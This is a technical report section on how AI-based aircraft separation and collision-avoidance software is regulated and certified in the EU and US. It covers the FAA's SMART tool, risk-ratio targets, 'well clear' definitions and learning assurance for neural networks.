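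### The European rules

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk systems apply to aircraft and air traffic control equipment indirectly, through aviation rules. Under Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law, the European Commission must take those requirements into account for any AI safety component when it writes detailed rules for aircraft, air traffic management or drones. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An applicant will meet them in the form that EASA and the Commission give them.

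EASA is writing that aviation version in a rulemaking task called RMT.0742. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the task into four parts:

- a general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation;
- generic guidance and acceptable ways of complying with it;
- changes to the rules for the fields that Article 108 covers;
- changes for other fields, such as aerodromes.

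On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA expects to maintain the current level of safety. EASA planned a second proposal with the changes for particular fields. Its September 2026 list of recent work includes the first proposal but no second one.

The second step matters to developers of separation software because the generic specifications describe what evidence an AI system needs, but an applicant seeks approval under the rules for a particular kind of equipment or service. The terms of reference list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, including separate ones for aircraft certification, air traffic services, ground equipment, drones and drone traffic services. Until the Commission amends the relevant one, an applicant can use the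 proposal to learn what EASA will probably want but cannot obtain approval by complying with it.

EASA has also based this task on the guidance for level 1 and level 2 machine learning that it published in March 2024. A service that separates aircraft without human oversight would be level 3, which that guidance does not cover. EASA published a proposed new issue of the guidance on 3 June 2026. But EASA's September agenda still listed reinforcement learning, the method behind many experimental separation policies, as an emerging technology.

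Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 already determines who must approve the equipment in a control centre, which it sorts into three groups. EASA must certify equipment that supports communication between controllers and pilots, and equipment that supports air traffic control by enabling the separation of aircraft or the prevention of collisions. For ground-to-ground communication, navigation and surveillance equipment, an approved design organisation declares that the design complies. Most other equipment, including equipment for managing traffic flow, needs only a statement of compliance, which the air traffic service provider can issue itself.

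A program that proposes turns to a controller would therefore need a certificate from EASA. A program that proposes departure times would normally need only a statement of compliance, even though a bad schedule can make the controller's work harder. A tool that removes conflicts by changing routes two hours ahead is difficult to classify, because it addresses the controller's problem on the flow manager's time scale.

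The certificate covers the equipment, and the organisation that uses it has separate duties. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, an air traffic service provider must assess the safety of any change to its system, including changes to procedures and staff work, before putting the change into operation. The competent authority, usually a national one, decides whether to review that assessment. Even if a manufacturer holds a certificate for a conflict resolver, the control centre that buys it must still show that its controllers can work with it safely.

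Drone traffic services come under Regulation (EU) 2021/664, which covers U-space, the EU's name for airspace in which drone operators must use certain digital services. Providers of these services need a certificate. One required service checks a planned flight against other plans and authorises it only if it does not overlap with them in space and time. Another informs the operator about nearby traffic. Neither orders a drone to turn during flight, and the regulation does not set detailed requirements for a provider that wants to add automatic conflict resolution. If the developer put the program on the drone instead, EU rules for drones and their operation would apply.

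This division makes it hard to reuse evidence. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues (2024) presented early results from HUCAN, a European research project that aims to develop a single certification framework for highly automated systems. With such a framework, a developer could show once that a conflict resolver works as intended, then add evidence about the people and equipment around it for each place it is used.

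### The United States, the United Kingdom and ICAO

In the United States, software aboard an airliner would follow the same route as ACAS X. The FAA has added a plan for AI, the 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once it is in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The roadmap also calls for proceeding incrementally, starting with lower-risk uses, and for relying on industry standards. It sets out work for the FAA and its partners but contains no criteria an applicant could meet to obtain approval.

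Air traffic control works differently, because the FAA provides the service itself. A company that builds software for controllers normally sells it to the FAA under a contract and does not apply for a certificate. The FAA's Air Traffic Organization assesses the risk of using the software, and another part of the agency, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, supervises that organisation. The same agency buys the product, uses it and judges whether it is safe. This makes it more important for the FAA to publish its assessments, because there may be no outside applicant submitting evidence for someone else to examine.

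In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight, which had needed individual waivers or exemptions. Under the proposed Part 108, manufacturers would declare that their drones comply with industry standards the FAA has accepted, instead of obtaining the type certificate that an airliner needs. A companion proposal, Part 146, would certify "automated data service providers", companies that run the software used to compare flight plans before take-off and check whether drones follow them. A learned conflict resolver could therefore come under Part 108 as equipment on the drone or under Part 146 as part of a service.

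| Where the program runs | Who acts on its output | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboard an airliner | The crew | Equipment and aircraft design approval from EASA | Technical standard order and installation approval from the FAA |
| In a control centre | The controller | EASA certificate for the equipment, plus the service provider's own safety assessment | The FAA's internal safety assessment |
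| In a drone traffic service | The drone's operator, or the drone itself | Certificate for the U-space service provider | Certificate for the data service provider, as proposed in 2025 |

The EU's AI Act does not apply in the United Kingdom. The UK Civil Aviation Authority published a strategy for regulating AI in 2024, based on government policy principles such as transparency and accountability. Like the FAA's roadmap, it sets a direction, and applicants must still follow the existing aviation rules.

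ICAO added the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xa to its international standards in November 2022, according to Bianco in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, the first part of a series for the trade publication Leeham News. The standard covers what the equipment must do, whatever method its designers used. Common rules for approving AI are much less advanced. EASA's September paper, which ICAO published with the conference documents, says that authorities should not feel obliged to copy one regulatory model, and suggests starting with shared terminology and questions.

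### SMART, a planning tool that affects controllers

The FAA had to make this kind of classification in 2026 for SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). On 22 June it awarded a contract to Air Space Intelligence, an American software company. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years, as Shepardson reported in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (2026). The FAA's award announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes two linked systems. One will help the FAA's national command centre balance traffic against capacity. The other, SMART, uses the same data to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

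SMART went into use around Washington on 21 September. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, and predicts where congestion will develop. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to follow them. Controllers keep responsibility for separation.

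On that description, SMART would be at EASA's level 1, since people make every decision. It belongs to ICAO's strategic conflict management layer. Frank Matus of Thales, a company bidding for the work, made the same distinction in April when he told FLYING that SMART was "not about the safety-critical air traffic management function" that controllers perform. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) reports another participant saying much the same. Suppliers have an interest in a classification that requires less evidence, but the description fits the system the FAA put into use.

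A hazard assessment must still cover what happens when SMART is wrong. If it fails completely, the FAA can return to its older planning tools, and the main result is delay. A wrong forecast is more troublesome. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the controllers of one sector, a block of airspace under one team, can safely handle 15 aircraft at a time. SMART forecasts 10, so managers accept its recommendation to send 4 more, expecting 14. But the forecast missed 4 flights that are avoiding a storm, and 18 aircraft arrive. The controllers can hold aircraft back or refuse more traffic, and they will probably keep everyone apart, but they have less margin at a time when bad weather is already making their work harder.

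Lawmakers and controllers raised a broader form of this concern. In a letter of 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend SMART because they had seen no safety evaluation and knew of no effort to train staff. Four days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review it. Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*, quotes their fear that it could interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". The fear of hallucination comes from language models, which sometimes invent facts. Shepardson describes SMART as predictive analytics, which is more likely to fail by producing a plausible but wrong forecast.

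The controllers' union told Daleo (2026, *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*) that it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART. With ACAS X, pilots and controllers could raise objections in the committees that wrote the standard, before the system was finished. SMART needed no such standard because it was classified as a planning tool, so pilots and controllers lost the usual opportunity to object.

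The government answered that controllers remain in charge. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI", and his department said that it produces recommendations for experts to consider and does not actively manage aircraft in flight. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls it a "planning layer" and states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The next sentence reads "SMART helps them do that". The FAA therefore treats SMART as a planning tool but also credits it with helping to keep aircraft apart.

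The answer establishes who is responsible but not how much the advice influences decisions. A controller can see that a proposed turn leads towards another aircraft, whereas a facility manager can reject a recommendation but has no practical way to recalculate a forecast built from 200 data streams. The result of EASA's test for tools would depend on whether anybody independently verifies the forecast before relying on it. If nobody does, the FAA would need evidence that SMART's errors are rare enough, or that controllers can cope with them, even though SMART doesn't give controllers instructions.

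The US government also classifies the AI its agencies use. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office lists AI in traffic control systems among the uses it treats as high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact with an independent review and train the operators. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had classified SMART as high-impact. On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was expanding SMART to all 22 of its en route control centres. According to Ryan, it did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training when it made the announcement.

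The expansion came 50 days after the launch, although the FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation period. The agency credited SMART with helping to change the routes of 180 flights. On average, each of them took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. These figures support the claim that SMART makes flights more efficient, but they don't measure the hazard in the example above. To measure it, the FAA would have to compare forecast with actual traffic in each sector and count how often controllers received more traffic than they could comfortably handle.

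Bianco, who worked in the FAA's air traffic organisation for 23 years, argued in May that the debate over SMART ignored a better precedent, ACAS X. ACAS X can override a controller's instruction, yet it caused little controversy, which Bianco attributes to the strict limits on its authority and some 15 years of verification. The FAA intended to put SMART into use about four months after choosing a supplier. Bianco is right that authorities should look at what a system may do rather than whether it counts as AI. But Bianco also writes that ACAS X has been operating on commercial aircraft for years, which AIN's June report contradicts. And 15 years of verification is a poor standard for a scheduling tool, because people usually have hours to correct its mistakes.

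SMART's role may also grow. CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026) reports that in June an FAA adviser promised a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 ft and above. Duffy had described a more ambitious role on 17 April. He expected the software to notify a controller, an hour and a half or two hours ahead, that a slight change to one aircraft's path would remove a conflict, Travel Tomorrow reported. Such a notice would name a conflict and propose a manoeuvre, like the program that suggests turns. In the European Union, the equipment that delivered it to a controller would probably need a certificate. The FAA would have to reopen its own hazard assessment and consider, for example, whether the new path could bring the aircraft into conflict with a third one.

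## Setting the performance requirement

After identifying which rules apply, an applicant must establish how well the function has to perform, so that testers have a number to compare with simulation results. Committees have agreed on such numbers for collision avoidance and for drones that avoid crewed aircraft, but no one has done so for most separation functions, whether or not those functions use machine learning.

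### From a collision rate to a risk ratio

An authority can start from a target level of safety, the highest rate of collisions or fatal accidents it will accept per flight hour. ICAO's target for the spacing of en route aircraft, for example, is five fatal accidents per billion flight hours in each dimension: along the track, across it and vertically. Engineers cannot test a single function against such a figure directly, because a collision happens only after several things have gone wrong. They therefore write the collision rate as a product:

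collisions per flight hour = E × S × P × R × C

E is the number of encounters per flight hour before anyone acts, and S is the share of those encounters that earlier layers fail to remove. P is the probability that a remaining encounter becomes a near mid-air collision (NMAC) if the function does nothing. R is the function's risk ratio, and C is the probability that an NMAC is a collision. Dividing the target by E × S × P × C gives the highest allowable R.

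Take a small delivery drone that must avoid crewed aircraft:

| Step | Assumption | Rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters before any protection | One every four days, with 10 flight hours a day | 0.025 |
| Encounters left after flight planning | Planning removes 60 per cent | 0.01 |
| NMACs without avoidance | 10 per cent of the remaining encounters | 0.001 |
| Collisions without avoidance | One in 1,000 NMACs | 1 in 1 million |
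| Target | | 1 in 4 million |

The drone's avoidance system therefore needs a risk ratio of 0.25 or lower. The flight hours, the effect of planning and the 10 per cent are invented. The encounter rate is the highest that the American standards body ASTM International allows for in its *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025). The share of NMACs that are collisions comes from *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (Underhill, Maki and colleagues, 2023). The target is roughly the rate at which general aviation aircraft, mostly small private ones, now collide in the United States, according to Katz and colleagues.

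The required ratio is sensitive to every assumption, including two that the developer of the avoidance system doesn't control. It falls to 0.125 if crewed traffic doubles, or to 0.1 if flight planning turns out to remove no encounters.

The multiplication also assumes the layers fail independently. Suppose a planning service and an avoidance system each leave 10 per cent of conflicts unresolved, so that together they should leave 1 per cent. If a faulty satellite position signal makes both fail in 2 per cent of conflicts, together they will leave about 3 per cent.

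JARUS, a group of aviation authorities that writes common rules for drones, divides the risk in a similar way. Its annex on collision risk, which a drone website reposted as *Anexo D Evaluacion del riesgo de colision de mitigaciones tacticas* (2024), starts with the risk that remains after planning measures. Avoidance during the flight must then cover the gap between that risk and the safety objective for the airspace.

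The calculation for a separation function must leave out collision avoidance, because ICAO does not count it towards the safety of separation. Researchers do not always do this. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a simulation study of learned separation for air taxis, multiplies its collision estimates by 0.005 to represent ACAS X, which it does not simulate, making them 200 times lower. That factor is about a third of the 0.016 estimated for TCAS in modelling where both aircraft carry it. The result may serve as an estimate of total risk, but it cannot show that the separation function is good enough.

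At the planning layer, ASTM's F3548-21, the standard for services that compare drone flight plans, requires a drone to spend at least 95 per cent of its flight time inside its reserved airspace. The drone can therefore be outside for up to three minutes in every hour of flight, and the standard sets no limit on how far. *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody had shown that services which meet the standard also meet a target level of safety.

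The method adds an assumption about how a drone's position varies around its plan, such as a normal distribution. It then calculates the collision risk for every pair of reserved volumes, adds up the results and divides by the total flight hours. The analysis shows that services should leave buffers between volumes, whereas the standard only forbids overlaps.

### What the existing standards require

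The main performance standards for collision avoidance and detect-and-avoid use these boundaries, most of them collected by Riedel (2025), in *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*:

| Document | Equipment | Loss of well clear | NMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTCA DO-385A | ACAS Xa and Xo, for large aeroplanes | Not covered | 500 ft horizontally, 100 ft vertically |
| RTCA DO-386 | ACAS Xu, for larger uncrewed aircraft | As in DO-365C | 500 ft, 150 ft |
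| RTCA DO-396 | ACAS sXu, for drones up to 25 ft across | 2,000 ft, 250 ft | 500 ft, 100 ft; between two small drones, 50 ft, 15 ft |
| RTCA DO-365C | Detect-and-avoid for drones above 55 lb flying under instrument rules | 4,000 ft, 450 ft, 35 seconds | Left to a separate system |
| ASTM F3442, 2023 edition | Detect-and-avoid for drones up to 25 ft across | 2,000 ft, 250 ft | 500 ft, 100 ft |

The DO-365C figures apply to en route encounters with aircraft that report their position electronically, and other cases have different values. Riedel attributes the 150 ft figure for ACAS Xu to ICAO, although most work on ACAS X uses 100 ft. An applicant who quotes a risk ratio should therefore state which definition it uses. Europe's standard for larger drones, ED-271, uses a rounded boundary that extends half a nautical mile horizontally and 500 ft vertically.

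For encounters with crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, ASTM's standard requires a drone's system to achieve a risk ratio of at most 0.30 for NMACs and a corresponding ratio of at most 0.50 for losses of well clear. A system that prevents only half the losses of well clear must therefore also reduce the share of the remaining losses that become NMACs by at least 40 per cent, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. DO-396 takes its risk ratios from the ASTM standard.

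These requirements are hard for a small drone to meet. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon Prime Air, reports that a drone can reliably detect and track such aircraft only at less than a kilometre. If it detects a light aeroplane at 800 metres and the two close at 60 metres per second, the aeroplane will cross the 2,000 ft (610 metre) boundary around the drone about three seconds later.

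Callari and colleagues compare two ways of choosing an escape direction. They calculate risk ratios by counting encounters in which the aircraft pass closer than a preset distance, instead of using the standard NMAC definition. These ratios are enough to rank the two methods, but they are not comparable with ASTM's 0.30.

A pass mark in an ASTM standard also has a different legal role from one in an RTCA standard. ASTM states that it does not intend the specification as a minimum standard for the FAA to cite in a technical standard order. Applicants can propose it as one way to meet the duty to see and avoid other aircraft, and the authority decides whether to accept it. ASTM's separate *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) sets out how to run the tests and what data to collect.

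### How "well clear" became a distance

Pilots judge by eye whether they are well clear of other aircraft, but engineers need a numerical boundary to calculate a risk ratio for losses of well clear. A Science and Research Panel that the US Department of Defense set up in 2011 worked on a definition. The panel treated well clear as a separation standard whose boundary lies where the risk of collision becomes unacceptable.

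To find that boundary, engineers generated encounters in which neither aircraft tried to avoid the other. They drew a trial boundary around the drone, picked out the encounters in which the other aircraft crossed it, and counted how many of those ended in an NMAC. If the share was too high, they enlarged the boundary. The panel's target was 1.5 per cent. It recommended a definition in 2014, and an RTCA committee adopted it, with changes, for DO-365. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) gives the current test for en route encounters. Two aircraft have lost well clear if all of these are true:

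- they would pass within 4,000 ft of each other horizontally if they kept their present speed and direction;
- a measure of the time left, known as modified tau, is 35 seconds or less;
- their vertical separation is 450 ft or less.

Modified tau is needed because time alone is a poor guide when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. The two can be dangerously close while the time to closest approach is still long. For aircraft more than 4,000 ft apart horizontally, the formula is

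modified tau = (r² − D²) ÷ (r × c)

where r is the horizontal distance between them, D is 4,000 ft and c is the speed at which they are closing. Inside 4,000 ft the time condition always holds. If they are closing at 300 knots, modified tau reaches 35 seconds when they are 3.1 nautical miles apart. At 100 knots it does so at 1.3 nautical miles.

Not all of these numbers came from simulation. According to Riedel, the 35 seconds is the TCAS setting for high altitude. The panel had proposed 700 ft vertically, but the committee reduced it to 450 ft. Aircraft under visual rules routinely cruise 500 ft above or below those under instrument rules, and many of these ordinary passes would have counted as losses of well clear under the larger figure.

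The boundary was too large for drones that rely on their own sensors to find aircraft without transponders, so researchers repeated the exercise with a looser target. NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019) lists four candidate boundaries, all with a vertical limit of 450 ft. With the smallest, at 1,500 ft and 15 seconds, 6.9 per cent of losses of well clear became NMACs, and the drone had to start its manoeuvre 1.6 nautical miles away. With the largest, at 2,500 ft and 25 seconds, the share fell to 3.7 per cent, but the drone had to start its manoeuvre 2.3 nautical miles away, which required a better sensor.

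Smearcheck, Adami and colleagues then tested the same candidates in many encounters with detect-and-avoid systems switched on, to see how each affected safety and everyday operation. RTCA chose the candidate that NASA had put at 5 per cent, a cylinder with a radius of 2,200 ft and no time condition.

Simple geometry gives the same figure. If aircraft that cross the cylinder are equally likely to pass at any horizontal distance up to 2,200 ft, 23 per cent will pass within 500 ft. If their vertical distances are also spread evenly up to 450 ft, 22 per cent will be within 100 ft. Multiplying the two gives 5 per cent.

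The panel also worked on small drones with ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA. ASSURE's *A2 Final Report* (2021) describes simulations of encounters between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. AOPA's *Safe separation defined* reported in May 2017 that the panel had a working definition. ASTM's standard now uses 2,000 ft and 250 ft, for which the same geometry gives 10 per cent. In January 2026, *Unifly Completes FAA-Led Detect-and-Avoid Safety Standards Project* (McNabb, 2026) reported on an ASSURE project that had tested the requirements in simulations and flights.

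The definition of "well clear" for drones is the most obvious case of simulation producing a standard for keeping aircraft apart. The simulations converted a target probability into a distance, but people had to choose the target, and they chose a different one each time. A loss of well clear is several times more likely to become a near mid-air collision (NMAC) for a small drone than for a large one, although an NMAC with a small drone is less likely to be an actual collision.

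The definition of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) has a weaker basis. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces its dimensions to a 1969 FAA study, which used pilots' estimates of distance in about 4,500 near misses from the previous year. In *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues instead derived a smaller equivalent for drones from the calculated risk of collision.

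### Where no agreed requirement exists

Several functions still lack part or all of a performance standard:

| Function | Closest document | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping air taxis well clear | The ACAS Xr standard, still in preparation | An agreed distance |
| Avoidance between small drones | DO-396 and ASTM F3442-25 | A binding risk ratio |
| Comparing drone flight plans | ASTM F3548-21 | Proof that compliance meets a target level of safety |
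| Learned separation during flight | The proposed Part 108, and a planned ASTM standard | The event to count and the pass mark |
| Advising a controller on conflicts | EASA's 2025 proposal on trustworthy AI | Any figure for how often the advice may be late or wrong |

The existing definitions of well clear do not suit air taxis well. The 2025 edition of ASTM's standard covers only aircraft up to 25 ft across and 100 knots, and many air taxi designs exceed both. The DO-365C distances suit aircraft with plenty of space around them. Under them, two air taxis flying side by side at the same height, on routes 1,500 ft apart, would be in permanent loss of well clear. Developers expect traffic at least that dense, so researchers choose their own distances. In the 2023 air taxi study, a collision is any approach within 10 metres horizontally, a distance based on aircraft size.

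Two documents could eventually set a performance requirement for machine-learning systems that keep drones apart. The first, ASTM's *New Specification for Cooperative Detect and Avoid System Requirements*, is a plan for a standard covering aircraft that broadcast their position. The standard may define new distances, and its risk criteria may differ from those in F3442. The second is the FAA's Part 108. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December. Publishing the rule would not be enough, because manufacturers would still need a suitable industry standard to comply with.

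In the meantime, each research group chooses its own simulator, traffic and definition of failure. This makes their results hard to compare, as Brittain, Alvarez and colleagues (2022) point out in *AAM-Gym*, a paper on a shared testbed for such algorithms.

When software advises a controller, safety depends on both, so the requirement would have to cover the pair, measured with working controllers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller working alone notices 99 of every 100 conflicts, and that a new tool detects 98. If the controller stays alert and still notices 99 of every 100 conflicts the tool misses, the pair will miss 1 conflict in 5,000. If the controller comes to rely on the tool and notices only half of what it misses, the pair will miss 1 in 100, the same as the controller alone. The tool's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a pass mark for the tool alone would not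 distinguish them.

### Why one safety number is not enough

The risk ratio does not count needless alerts, which can do harm beyond losing the crew's trust. Riedel points out that the resulting manoeuvres disturb other traffic and sometimes cause collisions. Underhill and colleagues therefore calculate one ratio for the NMACs that avoidance failed to prevent and another for those it caused.

DO-365C turns the alert rate into a testable requirement by dividing the space around a drone into zones. The system must alert inside the hazard zone and must not alert in the outermost zone. It may alert in between, but its average warning time has to exceed a set minimum. A learned function would need similar limits on when it must and must not alert, or training could improve its safety score by making it alert earlier and more often.

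The requirement should also limit delay. A separation service could prevent most losses of separation by putting every aircraft into a holding pattern at the first sign of a conflict, but operators would not use it. The AAM-Gym testbed therefore records how often aircraft have to hold, as well as losses of well clear and NMACs. Any limit on delay should specify the traffic density, because a policy that causes little delay among 10 aircraft may bring 50 to a standstill. Callari and colleagues build a related limit into the drone's manoeuvres. The drone keeps its planned forward speed and moves only a few tens of metres sideways or vertically, so that it stays clear of obstacles and neighbouring drone routes.

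A new function must also be compatible with TCAS and ACAS X on other aircraft. If a drone's system and an airliner's TCAS issue descent advisories at the same time, both aircraft are in danger, even though each advisory is sensible on its own. Riedel reports simulations in which a pair of aircraft with uncoordinated TCAS was at greater risk than a pair in which only one aircraft had TCAS.

Thipphavong, Cone and colleagues (2016) worked on this problem for the RTCA committee in *SC-228 Defining the Collision Avoidance Region for DAA Systems*. The solution was to restrict a drone's vertical advice once the aircraft are close enough for TCAS to act. Under the definition the US drone community accepted, the restriction starts when the aircraft are less than 50 seconds from closest approach and either within 800 ft vertically or less than 50 seconds from the same altitude.

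ACAS sXu also avoids the issue, but does so by having the small drone always give way, so that nobody else is expected to react. The drone carries no transponder, so crewed aircraft cannot detect it electronically, and the system's designers assume that pilots will not see it. This approach would not work for a learned function on an airliner or air taxi, because other aircraft will detect that aircraft and respond to it.

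Horizontal advice is especially hard to coordinate. Katz and colleagues explain that two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn the same way, for example both to their right, but should turn opposite ways when one is overtaking the other. The best combination is less clear when their paths cross.

A separation function also has to handle many aircraft at once, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of aircraft. Twelve aircraft form 66 pairs, and 40 form 780. If a turn resolves one conflict but creates another with a third aircraft three minutes later, a simulation of only the original pair will record a success. The requirement should therefore be a rate per flight hour in continuous traffic of a stated density, counting every conflict, whoever caused it.

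### How high the bar should be

An authority can require a new function to be at least as safe as the person or system it replaces, or it can set an absolute limit on collisions. The work on small drones illustrates the first approach. A drone's system replaces a pilot looking out of the window, so researchers tried to measure how well pilots do.

Underhill and colleagues simulated pairs of light aircraft and pairs of helicopters in which both pilots searched for each other and manoeuvred 10 seconds after a sighting. The risk ratio ranged from 0.004 to 0.24, depending on visibility and on how attentively the pilots searched. The researchers then multiplied it by 0.025, the estimated share of NMACs between crewed aircraft that are collisions. They did the same for a drone that just meets ASTM's 0.30, using a range of 0.0006 to 0.001 because a drone is smaller:

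| Pair | Collisions per encounter that would otherwise be an NMAC |
|---|---|
| Two crewed aircraft, best case | 0.0001 |
| Two crewed aircraft, worst case | 0.006 |
| A compliant drone and a crewed aircraft | 0.00018 to 0.0003 |

The drone does far better than the worst pair of pilots and up to three times worse than the best. The researchers conclude that it is at least as safe as pilots are today, because their model overstates how well pilots perform. The simulated pilots followed avoidance software that knew the other aircraft's exact position and speed. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the drone's size. For an air taxi as large as a light aeroplane, the same ratio would give 0.30 × 0.025 = 0.0075, which is worse than the worst pair of pilots. ASTM's pass mark therefore cannot simply be applied to air taxis.

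ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) tested how well pilots spot other aircraft. Across two projects, 137 pilots from a university flight school flew planned encounters without knowing that the test was about spotting traffic. In the later flights, they wore eye-tracking glasses. ASSURE used the results to model how quickly pilots notice other aircraft, simulated thousands of encounters, and found ASTM's ratios of 0.30 and 0.50 consistent with pilots' performance over most of the range it tested. In July 2025, ASTM opened a revision of its standard to consider this research and the work of Underhill and colleagues. The plan, *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), allows for new risk ratios if the evidence supports them. Underhill and colleagues suggest that more realistic estimates of pilots' performance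 could justify less strict ratios.

Engineers can compare a function with an incumbent, as they compared ACAS X with TCAS, without knowing how often encounters happen. Underhill and colleagues add that a pilot's duty to give way does not depend on how busy the airspace is. But the public's risk rises with the number of encounters, so if drones are exactly as safe as pilots in each encounter and there are ten times as many encounters, there will be ten times as many collisions. The incumbent can also be a poor standard. Katz and colleagues report that general aviation aircraft collide about 160 times as often per flight hour as jet transports, partly because their pilots depend so much on seeing each other.

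An absolute target deals with both problems, but it requires an encounter rate. Xue and colleagues note that authorities want to know the collision risk before they allow routine drone flights, yet only those flights will produce the data needed to calculate it. Simulated traffic can replace the missing data, but the result then depends on guesses about routes, missions and weather.

The sounder approach is to set both a risk ratio for the function and a limit on total collisions for the operation. ASTM's standard comes close to this by combining its ratios with an assumption that a drone meets crewed aircraft no more than once every four days. An operator whose drones meet them more often cannot rely on the ratios alone.

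The collision risk under human controllers is unknown, so an authority cannot yet use it as the standard for a machine-learning service that would take over a controller's work. An absolute target set without knowing that risk could be too strict and exclude a service safer than today's controllers, or too loose and admit one that is less safe. An authority could start by having controllers and the software handle the same simulated traffic and counting losses of separation for both.

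## Assuring the development of a learned component

Testers can check software against a performance requirement, but tests never find every fault, so authorities also want evidence of how the developer built the software. For conventional software, DO-178C lists the tasks that produce this evidence. Many of these tasks make little sense for a neural network, so EASA and the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee are developing replacements. A developer could already follow most of the resulting process, but the committee's draft standard excludes collision avoidance logic and everything trained by reinforcement learning.

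### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's replacement is called "learning assurance". Under the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, the developer must show with adequate confidence that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must also perform at the specified level, generalise and be robust. It generalises if it works on inputs that were not in its training data, and it is robust if small disturbances, such as noise in an image, do not change its output much.

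Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs up from tests of single units to tests of the whole system. In 2020 EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds camera-based systems for aircraft, turned the V into a W in a joint research project. The first half of the W runs from requirements and data down to training, then up to a check of the trained model. The second half runs down to the software and hardware that will fly, then up to tests of the finished component.

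Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper (2024) sets objectives for each step. It is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EASA says what developers must achieve but not which tools or processes they should use. MLEAP, a two-year research project, looked for concrete ways to meet the objectives (final report announced in EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*).

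The committee's draft, ED-324/ARP6983, applies the process to a "machine-learning constituent". SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, defines this as one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, assured as a single entity. In a camera-based traffic detector, the constituent would include the code that resizes each image and the code that turns the network's scores into a position. The camera and the software that chooses a manoeuvre would be outside the constituent and covered by existing standards.

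The boundary of the learned component matters because a network can fail even when nothing is wrong with its weights. If the resizing code on the aircraft blurs small objects slightly more than the code used in training, distant aircraft may disappear from the image before the network receives it, and a reviewer who examined only the network would not find the problem.

### From requirements to a trained network

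Engineers first assign the constituent its share of the system's requirements. For example, using invented numbers, a drone might meet its risk ratio only if the detector reports 97 of every 100 light aircraft before they come within 800 metres. The requirement must also limit false reports and state the operational design domain, such as daylight and a minimum visibility. A reviewer can trace each requirement on the resulting list to the hazard assessment or to the system's performance requirement.

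Unlike an ordinary software requirement, the 97 per cent requirement permits errors. A detector that misses 2 aircraft in 100 complies, although a conventional program with the same error rate would be faulty. SAE International and EUROCAE openly treat safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. The engineers who design the rest of the system therefore have to plan for missed aircraft.

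The next step is data management. The developer writes requirements for the data, collects and labels the images, and divides them into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate designs and a test set for the final check. All the images from a flight should go into the same set, because a camera that takes ten images a second produces long runs of almost identical pictures. If the images were divided at random, pictures of the same encounter would end up in both the training set and the test set, and the detector could score well by recognising an encounter it was trained on.

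Labels need checking too. If the people who label the images overlook distant aircraft, the network learns to treat those aircraft as background, and a test set labelled by the same people will count its misses as correct answers. Bezzecchi and colleagues list completeness, accuracy and correct labelling among the qualities that EASA expects developers to define and verify. The evidence from this step is the data requirements, the results of checking the data against them and a record of each item's source.

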